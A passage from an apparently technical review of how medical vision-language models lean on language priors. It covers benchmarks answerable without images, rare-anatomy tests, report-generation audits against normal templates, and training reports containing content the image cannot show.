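For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.8% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 71%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had average scores between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks. Scores tended to be highest on the medical benchmarks.

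The mirage score doesn't subtract lucky guesses. MicroVQA has five options per question, so guessing at random gives 20% accuracy, which alone would give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of 33%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a set of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that is right 80% of the time with images would have a mirage score of about 63% if it guessed at random without them.

Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images was always larger than the improvement from adding them, but other results in the paper don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, an improvement of 36.7 points.

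A separate experiment shows more clearly how well a model can answer from text alone. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat the frontier vision-language models, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have learned the test questions in its original training.

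This result shows that a high score on ReXVQA can come entirely from patterns in the questions and answer options. It doesn't mean that the small model can diagnose chest X-rays. The model had trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test, and the radiologists presumably hadn't.

### Why an instruction to guess lowers accuracy

To find questions that a model can answer without the image, researchers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, the instruction lowered accuracy in 23 of the 30 academic subjects and raised it in 5.

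One proposed explanation is that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the facts in the question, while a model given no warning answers as it would in an ordinary image test, using patterns it has learned from such tests. The model given no warning often describes an image that would lead to its chosen answer. Consistent with this explanation, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate when the prompt named the benchmark. It may have seen the same or similar questions in training.

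The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't examine the model's internal workings, and the warning also changed the prompt, which still instructed the model to answer from the image. Researchers who tell a model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

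Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. They give every model they want to compare the benchmark questions without the images, and without warning that the images are missing, and delete each question that at least one model answers correctly. They then test all the models with images on the remaining questions. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks.

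Some of the deleted questions contained no clues to their answers. If three models picked at random from five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so B-Clean would delete about half of a benchmark even if its text contained no clues. Many of the remaining questions also have text that suggests a wrong answer, which helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, lower than random guessing.

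Asadi and colleagues therefore use the cleaned scores only to compare the models in the group. Even that comparison needs care, because the two models that changed places on two of the three benchmarks are now only about ten questions apart on one and five on the other.

### Did the models ignore the images they had?

Results on two of the cleaned benchmarks are evidence that the models do use the images. With images, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 72.8% of the MMMU-Pro questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without them. On the cleaned version of MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level medical questions with five options, the three models scored between 39.1% and 52.3%. They are very unlikely to have reached these scores without using the images. Their scores on the cleaned MicroVQA, 15.4% to 23.2%, are too low to show that they used the images there.

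Asadi and colleagues state that they are not claiming models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) judges whether a model used an image by comparing the model's answers with and without it, and calls the resulting label a proxy. Removing an image changes the model's situation, as did the noise and cat pictures in the chest X-ray audit. A more direct test gives the model a real image that contradicts what it would expect.

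### Real images of unusual anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The images include X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and photographs. Most questions are simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side the tip of the heart is on. Across 25 models, accuracy averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy.

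The wrong answers usually described normal anatomy. When a patient had extra fingers or toes, the models answered five in 74% of cases. When a patient's two kidneys had fused into one, the models answered two in 96%. Counting five fingers on a six-fingered hand misses a finding, but reporting two separate kidneys also describes anatomy that the image doesn't show.

If a model ignored the images completely, it would give the typical answer equally often for both groups. The published figures allow an approximate check, because the typical answer is correct for the typical images.

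| Who answered | Typical answer, typical images | Typical answer, atypical images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 11.7% | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 50.0% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 49.1% | 30.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 44.0% | 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 76.0% | 11.0 |

All five models responded to the images, but far less than the students did. This difference isn't enough to tell whether the language model overrode what the encoder detected or the encoder failed to capture the unusual part. When Mayer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around each structure, the number of boxes was correct for 83.7% of typical images and 9.9% of atypical ones. The model therefore also makes the error when it answers by marking locations, which fits either explanation.

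### How the prompt sets the expectation

Mayer and colleagues tried to correct the bias by warning eight models that an image might show rare anatomy. Seven improved by 4 to 14 points on the atypical images, and GLM-4.5V got worse by 6. With a much stronger prompt, the researchers reversed the gap for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the model that the image was likely to show atypical anatomy, named the atypical answer, and asked for a different answer only if the image directly supported one.

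With this prompt, GPT-5's accuracy on atypical images rose from 44% to 95%, which isn't surprising because the prompt contained the correct answer. The results on typical images are more informative, because the suggested answer was false for those. GPT-5's accuracy on them fell from 80% to 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 43%. Llama 4 Maverick's fell less, from 67% to 57%. The models were instructed to favour the suggested answer, but the medical students had found most of these images easy.

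A language prior depends on the text in the prompt, so the same model can lean towards normal anatomy for one question and towards disease for another. The likely answer to a question about the number of kidneys is two, but a request for a final diagnosis probably appears more often with images that show disease. This may explain why Gemini 3 Pro described melanomas and heart attacks without an image, despite the bias towards ordinary anatomy.

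Mayer and colleagues asked ten models whether anything atypical was visible in images from a single set. Most models answered Yes for the majority of both the typical and the atypical images. Some of the typical images may have shown unrelated abnormalities, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this task, named the actual variant in only 34.1% of the atypical images it had flagged.

The direction also reversed when the question was about treatment. For 70 of the images, Mayer and colleagues asked the models to choose between a routine option and a more cautious one, such as an ordinary follow-up scan or a referral for genetic counselling. GPT-5 was right for 88.6% of patients with atypical anatomy, who needed the cautious option, and for 22.9% of those with typical anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern. Overall, the three models scored between 49% and 61%,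 while always choosing the cautious option would have scored 50%. In several cases, a model justified the cautious option with a finding that was not in the image.

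## How do report collections teach a model what to expect?

A report-writing model takes most of its expectations from the radiologists' reports in its training data. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each word the radiologist wrote, given the image and the words before it.

Researchers call the quantity that this procedure reduces the loss. *Automated Radiology Report Generation Based on Topic-Keyword Semantic Guidance* (2025) gives it in its usual form. With v for the visual tokens and w₁ to wₙ for the n words of the report, and leaving out the prompt, it is

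loss = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁ | v) + log P(w₂ | v, w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | v, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

A word that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the training loss, and an unexpected word adds a lot. The loss weights every word equally, so in "there is no pneumothorax", "is" counts as much as "no", although only a mistake about "no" could leave a collapsed lung untreated.

The logarithm for a single word splits into two parts:

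log P(word | earlier words, image) = log P(word | earlier words) + log [P(word | earlier words, image) ÷ P(word | earlier words)]

The term log P(word | earlier words) comes from the language prior, and the ratio measures what the image adds. The ratio's logarithm is zero when the image makes no difference and negative when the image makes the radiologist's word less likely. Its average over many words and images is the conditional mutual information, which *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses to measure how much a model depends on images.

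### One stock sentence, word by word

The table gives made-up but plausible probabilities for each word in the example sentence "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", written about a patient who has neither. Loss is in bits, so a word with a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit and one with 25% has a loss of 2.

| Word | Probability from earlier words | Probability with the image as well | Loss that the image removes |
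|---|---|---|---|
| There | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| is | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| no | 60% | 90% | 0.58 bits |
| pleural | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| effusion | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| or | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A model that assigned equal probability to each of 30,000 words would have a loss of about 104 bits on this sentence. Learning how radiologists write reduces the loss to 4.2 bits, and also using the image reduces it to 3.7. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from learning the wording, and the image matters for one of the sentence's seven words.

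Training still rewards the model for using the image. Once the model has learned the wording of reports, only the image can help it predict "no" more accurately. The reward is larger when the patient has an effusion and the radiologist writes "There is a small left pleural effusion", because "a", "small" and "left" all depend on what the image shows. But such sentences are a minority in most collections, and a weak signal from the encoder makes it harder for the model to improve its predictions by using the image.

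Measurements on general, non-medical images show the same unevenness. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) had the model LLaVA caption an image, then supplied the same caption without the image, and found that many words had almost the same probability both times. The first words of a sentence depended more on the image, and later words mostly followed the text. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared each image with an uninformative one and also found that the probability dropped most for the first word and for a few words with visual content. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) found that in LLaVA-1.5's training data, the image helped more with words about visible things than with function words such as "the".

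To counter this, some developers of medical models change how they train them. *MRI2Rep* (2026), a model for liver MRI, is trained with a random share of the earlier words blanked out, so that it relies less on them. It also has to predict from the image alone whether the liver contains a lesion. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) goes further with CT scans. One of its two training modes hides every word of the report except the section headings, and the model has to predict the whole text from the image.

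### Why reports are so predictable

Most sentences in a typical report describe something normal. Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, put the share at about 76% in IU X-ray, a public collection of chest radiographs and reports from Indiana University.

Report collections also contain few of the possible combinations of findings. *Chest X-ray Report Generation through Fine-Grained Label Learning* (2020) described chest X-ray findings with 457 detailed labels, which allow 2⁴⁵⁷ combinations. Its database of over 232,000 reports contained only 924 combinations, so each occurred about 250 times on average. The ranked list of sentences for these 924 combinations had 5,246 distinct entries.

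Even whole findings sections recur word for word. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), an audit of report-writing models, counted how many normal reports in several training collections contained each collection's most common findings section. The counts were 1,136 of 62,101 normal reports in MIMIC-CXR, 28 of 682 in IU X-ray, and 16 of 227 in CheXpert Plus, a collection from Stanford. In CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans, at least 955 of the 2,198 normal reports belonged to one group with closely similar wording.

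Hospitals' conventions add to this. A report usually covers its topics in a set order, so a model can use its position in the text to predict which organ comes next. The prompt in *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (2026) describes what it calls the standard CheXpert format. The history and the comparison with earlier images come first, then numbered findings from the most urgent to the normal ones, then one of three fixed summary codes. These patterns are regular enough for developers to build software around them. *Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Reinforced Agent for Medical Image Report Generation* (2018) took sentences from a database of templates, using the most frequent wording in each group. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning-based Research on Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes systems that extract a template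 from the whole training set and fill in the details.

Radiologists can word reports on the same study very differently, though, which *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) treats as well known. The 1,136 identical passages are less than 2% of the normal reports in MIMIC-CXR. The model has to learn several ways of saying that the lungs are clear, but most reports say it in some form.

When two findings often occur together, a model that has written one in a report is more likely to add the other. If pleural effusions are common in patients with an enlarged heart, writing "the heart is enlarged" raises the model's probability of an effusion before the image is taken into account. Suppose this prior probability rises from 40% to 70%. The prior odds are then 2.3 to 1, so the model will report an effusion even when the image is weak evidence against one. *CWCD* attributes some invented findings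 to such pairs, and adds that models attend less to the visual tokens as the report gets longer. It proposes writing the findings separately under eight headings, such as the pleura or the bones, and comparing the word probabilities with those for a partly masked X-ray.

### When every patient gets the same report

Some models write much more repetitive reports than the ones they learned from. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, tested four models on chest CT scans from CT-RATE. The model CT-CHAT gave the same normal report for 28.9% of the scans, and SAMF did so for 20.8%. The corresponding share among the radiologists' reports was 0.8%.

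The repetition coincided with missed findings. The four models found between 0% and 8.8% of cases for the rarest quarter of the 18 findings in the test, and between 18.7% and 30.0% for the most common quarter.

The way software picks words can make a model repeat a common phrase more often than radiologists do. Suppose a model gives "no" a 60% probability after "There is", whoever the patient is. If the software always picks the most probable word, it will write "no" after every "There is", although radiologists did so only 60% of the time. Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* that this method produces safe, generic radiology reports that leave out clinical terms. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities makes the reports more varied, but they found that it risks introducing new bias. It also can't make reports more accurate if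 the probabilities don't depend on the patient, because "no" would appear as often as in radiologists' reports but regardless of what each patient's image shows.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues suspect that next-word training is the underlying cause, because it favours common wording over weak evidence in a large, mostly normal scan. They tested part of this idea by building models with three different vision encoders. They scored each model with macro-F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of statements that are correct and averages the result over all findings.

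| Vision encoder | Simple classifier on the encoder's output | Model trained to write reports |
|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 38.5% | 18.9% |
| Curia | 46.4% | 18.4% |
| HLIP | 51.2% | 19.3% |

Better encoders helped the classifier but made almost no difference to the reports. The encoders therefore supplied information that the report-writing models did not use.

To avoid this, the researchers built CLarGen, which detects findings with a separate classifier, retrieves similar reports and then has a language model write the text. With the HLIP encoder it reached 48.6%, and it found 62.8% of the rare cases. However, CLarGen differs from the other models in several ways. For instance, its classifier gives extra weight to rare findings during training, and its language model has had medical training. The comparison therefore supports the suspicion about next-word training but doesn't isolate the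 effect of that training.

### Reports written without an image

If reports are so predictable, a program can write a plausible one without receiving the image. Researchers have used such programs as baselines for some time. For example, *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) included a language model trained only on reports, to give context to the scores of systems that use the radiograph.

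Pino and colleagues compared published models on IU X-ray with several simple programs. One picked a random report from the training set. Another always submitted the same report, made up of common normal sentences. In their example, this report said the heart was normal, the lungs were clear, and there was no pneumothorax or effusion. The patient had an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs, so two of the three sentences were wrong.

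The fixed report scored close to the best models on word overlap with the radiologists' text. It also got 91.5% of the labels right across 14 findings, because most findings are absent in most patients. A published model from 2019 reached 91.6%.

A measure that gives equal weight to patients with and without a finding removes this advantage. On this measure, the fixed report scored 50.0% and the random reports 50.8%, both at chance level. Two ordinary networks that Pino and colleagues trained on images and reports scored 50.5% and 50.8%. Although these networks received the radiographs, their reports were no better than random ones for these 14 findings. They were small systems from 2020, and the result is weak evidence about current models.

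### How RadMatch counts errors

Corbière and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10 newer models for chest X-rays and 13 for CT. Seven of the eight authors work at Raidium, a Paris company that develops radiology models. Some of the eight also developed Jolia, one of the CT models.

RadMatch, their scoring method, uses a language model (Gemma 4 31B in the main results) to split the radiologist's report and the generated report into single findings. It then pairs the findings that describe the same thing and looks for differences. Each finding gets one of four grades of importance: critical, urgent, notable or routine. The main score is the number of "significant errors" per report, meaning errors that involve a finding graded above routine.

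For example, a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologist writes that there is no clot but that the lungs contain excess fluid (pulmonary edema). The generated report doesn't mention clots, says there is no edema and adds pneumonia. RadMatch counts the omission, the contradiction and the unsupported pneumonia as three significant errors. It would not count an error if the model left out a routine remark that nothing else is wrong.

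Corbière and colleagues had three radiologists check RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies. The radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors RadMatch identified, but disagreed more often with its ratings of their importance. They downgraded 25 of 100 errors that RadMatch had labeled significant and upgraded only 10 others.

### A normal report for every patient

The audit compares each model with a normal template, one fixed report of a healthy patient. Corbière and colleagues built a template for each collection from only the normal reports in its training set. For MIMIC-CXR, they took the findings section that 1,136 reports shared and removed its last sentence. For some CT collections, they combined the most common normal sentence for each organ or section. The template contains no information about the patient, not even their sex.

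Three of the ten models made fewer significant errors than the template on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies. The table shows those three models, two weaker ones, and an empty report.

| Report | Findings missed or contradicted | Unsupported or misstated findings | Significant errors per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| CheXOne | 1.48 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
| MAIRA-2 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
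| Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 1.78 | 0.84 | 2.62 |
| Empty report | 2.86 | 0.00 | 2.86 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |

All the models in the table missed fewer findings than the template did, but a model does better than the template overall only if it recovers more findings than the number of unsupported ones it adds. Per report, CheXagent-2 recovered about one finding that the template missed and added about 0.6 unsupported ones. MedGemma 27B did worse than the template because of the unsupported findings it added.

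Corbière and colleagues tested the ten models on three chest X-ray collections. The model was statistically better than the template in 6 of the 30 runs, three on MIMIC-CXR and three on CheXpert Plus, where the test had only 62 studies. No model was reliably better on IU X-ray, where most patients are healthy and the template makes only 0.38 significant errors per report.

The CT models did worse. Of 41 runs, 38 were statistically worse than the template, one was level with it and two were better.

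| CT collection | Body part | Normal template | Empty report | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE | Chest | 2.11 | 2.09 | 1.67 (NV-Reason-CT) |
| CTRG-Chest | Chest | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.63 (CT-CHAT) |
| Merlin-CT | Abdomen | 5.34 | 5.40 | 5.38 (nnFoundationViT) |
| AMOS-MM | Abdomen and pelvis | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.79 (NV-Reason-CT) |

*Significant errors per report.*

On CT, the template and an empty report scored almost the same, so most models did worse than both. On Merlin-CT, nnFoundationViT recovered 1.27 findings per report that the template missed, but made 1.31 unsupported claims. The other models on that collection missed nearly as much as the template and made between 0.9 and 3.2 unsupported claims per report. They therefore scored worse than the template because of their unsupported claims, even though missed findings made up most of their errors.

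Training on other reports from the same collection helped. The model had this training in 14 of the 41 runs, including the two that beat the template and the one that tied with it. The other 27 runs all did worse than the template. Both the scans and the reports differ between collections, so these results don't show whether the language prior or the vision encoder transferred badly.

### Is the comparison fair to the models?

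The template has a built-in advantage on unsupported findings because it contains only normal statements and so can't invent an abnormality. Its few errors of this kind come from statements that contradict the radiologist. It is useless for diagnosis, since it describes every sick patient as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR it conveyed 13% of the significant findings, compared with 49% for CheXagent-2, and the findings it conveyed were most likely ones that the radiologist had also described as normal.

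The score also gives unsupported and missed findings equal weight. A hospital might prefer a false alarm, which a radiologist can delete, to an omission, so Corbière and colleagues recalculated the CT results with less weight on unsupported findings. At half weight, 7 of the 41 runs beat the template, and at a quarter weight 13 did. Reducing the weight also partly corrects for another problem, which is that RadMatch can overrate added findings. On a separate set of CT reports with deliberately inserted errors, RadMatch counted 1.15 significant errors per report while radiologists counted 0.77, and the radiologists considered 71% of the added findings insignificant. If it does the same here, it lowers the models' scores but not the template's.

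A more serious weakness is that RadMatch treats any finding the radiologist didn't mention as absent. In one CT-RATE study, NV-Reason-CT reported a catheter leading into the stomach, and RadMatch counted it as an error because the radiologist hadn't mentioned one. The patient was on a breathing tube, and such patients often have a feeding tube too, so the model may well have been right.

To match the template, the best run on CTRG-Chest would need 43% of its unsupported claims not to count as errors, and the best run on AMOS-MM would need 69%. About half as many would be enough if the claims were true findings that the radiologist left out, because the template would then have missed them. Shares that large are possible. A radiologist who reviewed reports by MAIRA-2 accepted many more sentences than had been confirmed by comparison with reference reports. But that review involved one reader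 and chest X-rays, and nobody has done the same check for these CT models. On Merlin-CT, where 3% would be enough, the best model and the template are tied.

### Atelectasis in every second scan

The audit's figures for single findings avoid much of this uncertainty because they compare how often a model reports a finding in patients who have it and in patients who don't.

| Model and finding (CT-RATE) | Reference reports it | Reference omits it | Ratio |
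|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT, atelectasis | 57% | 49% | 1.2 |
| CT-CHAT, emphysema | 65% | 58% | 1.1 |
| CT-CHAT, lung nodules | 64% | 60% | 1.1 |
| NV-Reason-CT, atelectasis | 47% | 11% | 4.3 |

*Share of studies in which the model states the finding.*

The ratio is a likelihood ratio for the model's statement. If a quarter of patients have atelectasis, a CT-CHAT report that mentions it raises the probability that the patient has it from 25% to 28%, while an NV-Reason-CT report that mentions it raises the probability to 59%. A doctor learns almost nothing from CT-CHAT's statement, even though it is correct for many of the patients.

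Incomplete reference reports can't explain the difference between the two models, because Corbière and colleagues evaluated both against the same reports. The ratio alone also doesn't show whether CT-CHAT's encoder fails to detect atelectasis or its language model doesn't use what the encoder detects. In either case, the model would rely on how often the word appears in reports. CT-CHAT uses the CT-CLIP encoder, and the classifier test by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues suggests that this encoder provides more information about findings in general than the reports contain.

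Their results for CT-CHAT also differ from the audit's. In their tests it mostly missed findings, including four fifths of the common ones, but in the audit it reported atelectasis, emphysema and nodules in about half or more of all studies. The two groups may have used different prompts or settings. A small change like this could plausibly make a model that relies only weakly on the image switch between a normal template and a list of common abnormalities.

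Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, is the clearest case of a model reporting a finding out of habit. It reported a hysterectomy, the surgical removal of the uterus, in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies. The rate was 86% among patients whose reference report described a prostate, and 76% among such patients in AMOS-MM, a collection that Merlin had not trained on. Claims that an organ had been removed made up over 90% of Merlin's unsupported significant claims on both collections.

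A reported hysterectomy is wrong if the patient has a prostate, even when the reference report doesn't mention the operation. Merlin was trained on reports from the same collection, and it is very unlikely that 84% of them described hysterectomies. The audit doesn't explain the error. Radiologists may describe a normal uterus or prostate in many different ways but a hysterectomy in nearly the same words each time. The hysterectomy phrase could then be the most probable one at that point in the report, even if most patients never had the operation.

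## What do training reports say that the image cannot show?

A radiologist usually knows why a doctor ordered the scan, can open the patient's earlier images, and sometimes phones the ward before finishing the report. Some of this information goes into the report. A model trained on the report but given only one image therefore has to predict uninferable content, meaning statements that nobody could derive from that image.

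| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Clinical history | "Known heart failure." |
| Earlier treatment | "The drain was removed yesterday." |
| Another view | "The side view shows a nodule behind the heart." |
| Another scan | "This corresponds to the rib fracture on CT." |
| Laboratory result | "With the raised white cell count, this is probably pneumonia." |
| Phone call | "Discussed with the ward doctor at 4 p.m." |
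| Recommendation | "Repeat the radiograph in six weeks." |
| Measurement on the original | "The nodule measures 6 mm." |

*Made-up examples.*

Training reports also contain comparisons with earlier examinations ("unchanged since Monday"), which are especially common. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to classify content that the image cannot show, found comparison words in 52.6% of the MIMIC-CXR training reports and recommendation words in 10.5%. These keyword counts are rough. For instance, "suggest" counts as a recommendation even in "the opacity suggests pneumonia".

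Measurements also cannot be inferred from the image, but for a different reason. A length in millimetres depends on the scale of the original file, which a model doesn't have if it receives only a resized picture. Resizing preserves the width of the heart relative to the chest, but not all radiologists report it as a number. In an example from *Reporting Practice Matters*, one radiologist may write "cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55" where another writes "mild cardiomegaly".

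The choice of which absent findings to mention also depends on information outside the image, such as the indication (the stated reason for the examination). Nguyen and colleagues found that, among patients with no reported pneumothorax, 42.7% of reports explicitly ruled one out when the indication mentioned pneumothorax, compared with 9.1% when it didn't. For fractures, the figures were 14.0% and 0.3%. Two identical normal radiographs can therefore have different reports that are both correct.

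Whether a statement is uninferable depends on what the model receives. A statement about a nodule visible only in the side view is uninferable for a model that gets the frontal image alone, but not for one that gets both views.

### Why training teaches the model to write it

Suppose 30% of training reports mention a phone call, and nothing in the images predicts which ones. If the model gives the mention a probability of q for every image, its average loss is

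loss(q) = −0.3 × log₂ q − 0.7 × log₂(1 − q)

| Probability given to the phone call | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.00 bits |
| 10% | 1.10 bits |
| 30% | 0.88 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 2.37 bits |

The loss is lowest at q = 0.3, where its slope, −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), is zero. A model that almost never mentioned phone calls would invent almost none, but its loss would be more than twice as high. Training therefore moves the model towards the 30% rate, although the model cannot determine which patients the statement applies to.

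The finished reports also depend on whether the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities (sampling) or always takes the most probable word (greedy decoding). The table gives the errors in 1,000 new reports if the only choice is whether to mention a call.

| Share of reports with the statement | Method | False statements | True statements left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Sampling | 210 | 210 |
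| 30% | Greedy | 0 | 300 |
| 60% | Sampling | 240 | 240 |
| 60% | Greedy | 400 | 0 |

Greedy decoding can produce an uninferable statement that occurs in fewer than half of the reports, because it compares the probabilities of words, not meanings. If 30% of reports continue with a phone call and the other 70% are spread over ten different continuations, at 7% each, the phone call is the most probable continuation and greedy decoding writes it for every patient.

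The image may also contain a partial clue to whether the report makes a comparison. A radiograph taken in bed suggests that the patient has been in hospital for some time and has had earlier scans. This can raise the probability of a comparison above 50% for these patients, even if the model has no earlier image.

### Findings that the model's copy has lost

Less obviously, a report can include an ordinary finding that the radiologist could see but that is missing from the image the model receives. For example, the radiologist reads the full-quality original and reports a small pneumothorax, and the software then shrinks the image until the thin rim of air disappears. Training still rewards the model for predicting the pneumothorax. The model can only do this from whatever tends to accompany one, such as a chest tube, which drains air from around the lung.

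In a made-up group of 1,000 patients, every pneumothorax is small and disappears when the image is resized. A pneumothorax is present in 30 of the 50 patients with a chest tube and in 19 of the 950 without one. A model minimizes its loss by giving the finding a 60% probability when a tube is visible and 2% when it isn't. If the model must either state or deny the finding and uses greedy decoding, it reports a pneumothorax in all 50 patients with a tube, including the 20 who don't have one. It misses all 19 pneumothoraces in the patients without a tube, which nobody has treated yet.

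The model would look fairly competent on a test, because 60% of its pneumothorax statements would be correct and it would find 30 of the 49 cases. The example follows from how training works, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

A finding visible only on the side view has the same effect, and cleaning the report can hide the problem. In one example, Nguyen and colleagues rewrite "Lateral view raises concern for pneumonia at the left lung base" as "Concern for pneumonia at the left lung base". The rewrite removes the reference to the side view, but a model with only the frontal image still has to predict a pneumonia that may not be visible there.

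### Cleaning the reports

Efforts to clean training reports began with removing comparisons to earlier exams. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) used language models to rewrite MIMIC-CXR reports without these comparisons or to delete the words that made them, then retrained a report-writing system on the edited reports.

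Deleting whole sentences that refer to earlier examinations is simpler. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of a model's reports referred to earlier examinations that the model had never received. Training on reports without such sentences reduced these references by 99.8% but lowered the score for correct findings by 4.0%. A sentence such as "the effusion is unchanged" contains a finding as well as a comparison, so deleting it removes both.

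Nguyen and colleagues used the language model Flan-T5-XXL to remove or rewrite references to earlier studies, treatments, imaging views, phone calls and recommendations while trying to keep the findings. The model applied seven rules, one at a time. For example, it changed "New large right pneumothorax" to "Large right pneumothorax" and "Resolved opacities in the left mid lung" to "No opacities in the left mid lung". The software discarded any edit that changed which conditions a labelling program found in the sentence.

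The cleaning was incomplete. It reduced the share of training reports with comparison words from 52.6% to 30.5%, and the share with recommendation words from 10.5% to 7.3%. The output matched a human's version word for word in 53.1% of 160 test sentences, although a different wording isn't necessarily wrong.

The researchers then trained LLaMA-7B, a language model, to write reports from a list of conditions that a separate image classifier had detected. LLaMA never receives visual tokens, so this is not quite a vision-language model. They compared three versions and used keywords to count the reports with content that cannot be inferred from the image.

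| Training reports | Indication supplied | Generated reports with uninferable content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 32.2% |
| Cleaned | Yes | 18.5% |
| Cleaned | No | 12.8% |

Cleaning reduced the share by about two fifths, while giving the model the indication raised it. According to one indication, a doctor had pulled a catheter the day before, and the model reported the removal of a chest tube. The keyword count includes this as a hallucination even though the model had been given the information. Another indication was a question about a new effusion after a drain, and the model wrote that the effusion had decreased, which nothing in its input could show.

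The indication still helped the model choose which absent findings to mention. The score for correct findings among the five most common conditions was slightly higher with the indication (42.7%) than without it (41.7%).

Later projects also clean reports for other kinds of scan. *VividMed* (2024) used Llama 3 70B to remove references to other views, earlier examinations and medical history from its training reports. Its developers would have preferred to give the model this information, but considered that infeasible for most datasets, including MIMIC-CXR and the chest CT collection CT-RATE, because those datasets don't contain all of it.

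### Supplying the missing inputs

MAIRA-2 is a good test of the other remedy because it can take the side (lateral) view, the indication, the previous image and report, and the Technique and Comparison sections of the current report. The Technique section lists the views taken, and the Comparison section indicates whether the radiologist consulted earlier scans. Bannur and colleagues removed some of these inputs from an earlier version of the model, either in both training and testing or only in testing. They tested the effect of removing the side view on 1,116 MIMIC-CXR studies that had one, and of removing the earlier examination on 2,181 studies that had one.

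| Side view and Technique section | Reports mentioning the side view | Macro-F1 for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied in training and testing | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Never supplied | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| Supplied in training only | 5.1% | 35.2% |

| Earlier examination and Comparison section | Reports making a comparison | Macro-F1 for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied in training and testing | 85.6% | 43.7% |
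| Never supplied | 75.8% | 39.3% |
| Supplied in training only | 38.6% | 35.8% |

Radiologists mentioned the side view in 35.6% of the reports in the first group. The model that never received the side view mentioned it in 36.1%, almost exactly the rate that gives the lowest loss when the input contains no clue about whether the report mentions it. Every patient in this group had a side view, so the model's mentions were often true of the examination, but nothing in its input supported them.

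The model trained with the side view learned to mention it mainly when it was provided. But the model also learned to use the extra inputs to find disease. When Bannur and colleagues withheld the side view and the Technique section, its F1 score for pleural effusion fell from 71.4% to 64.7%. A hospital that ran such a model without these inputs would get fewer invented references but less accurate findings.

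Some of the wording came from the text inputs alone. A version of the model trained and tested with the Technique section but without the side view still mentioned that view in 38.2% of reports, because the section indicates that the view exists.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, ran a similar experiment with MedGemma-4B. They trained one version on single images and another that also received additional views, the indication, the technique and up to two earlier studies. They tested both on single images alone and searched the generated reports for 33 words and phrases such as "new" and "stable".

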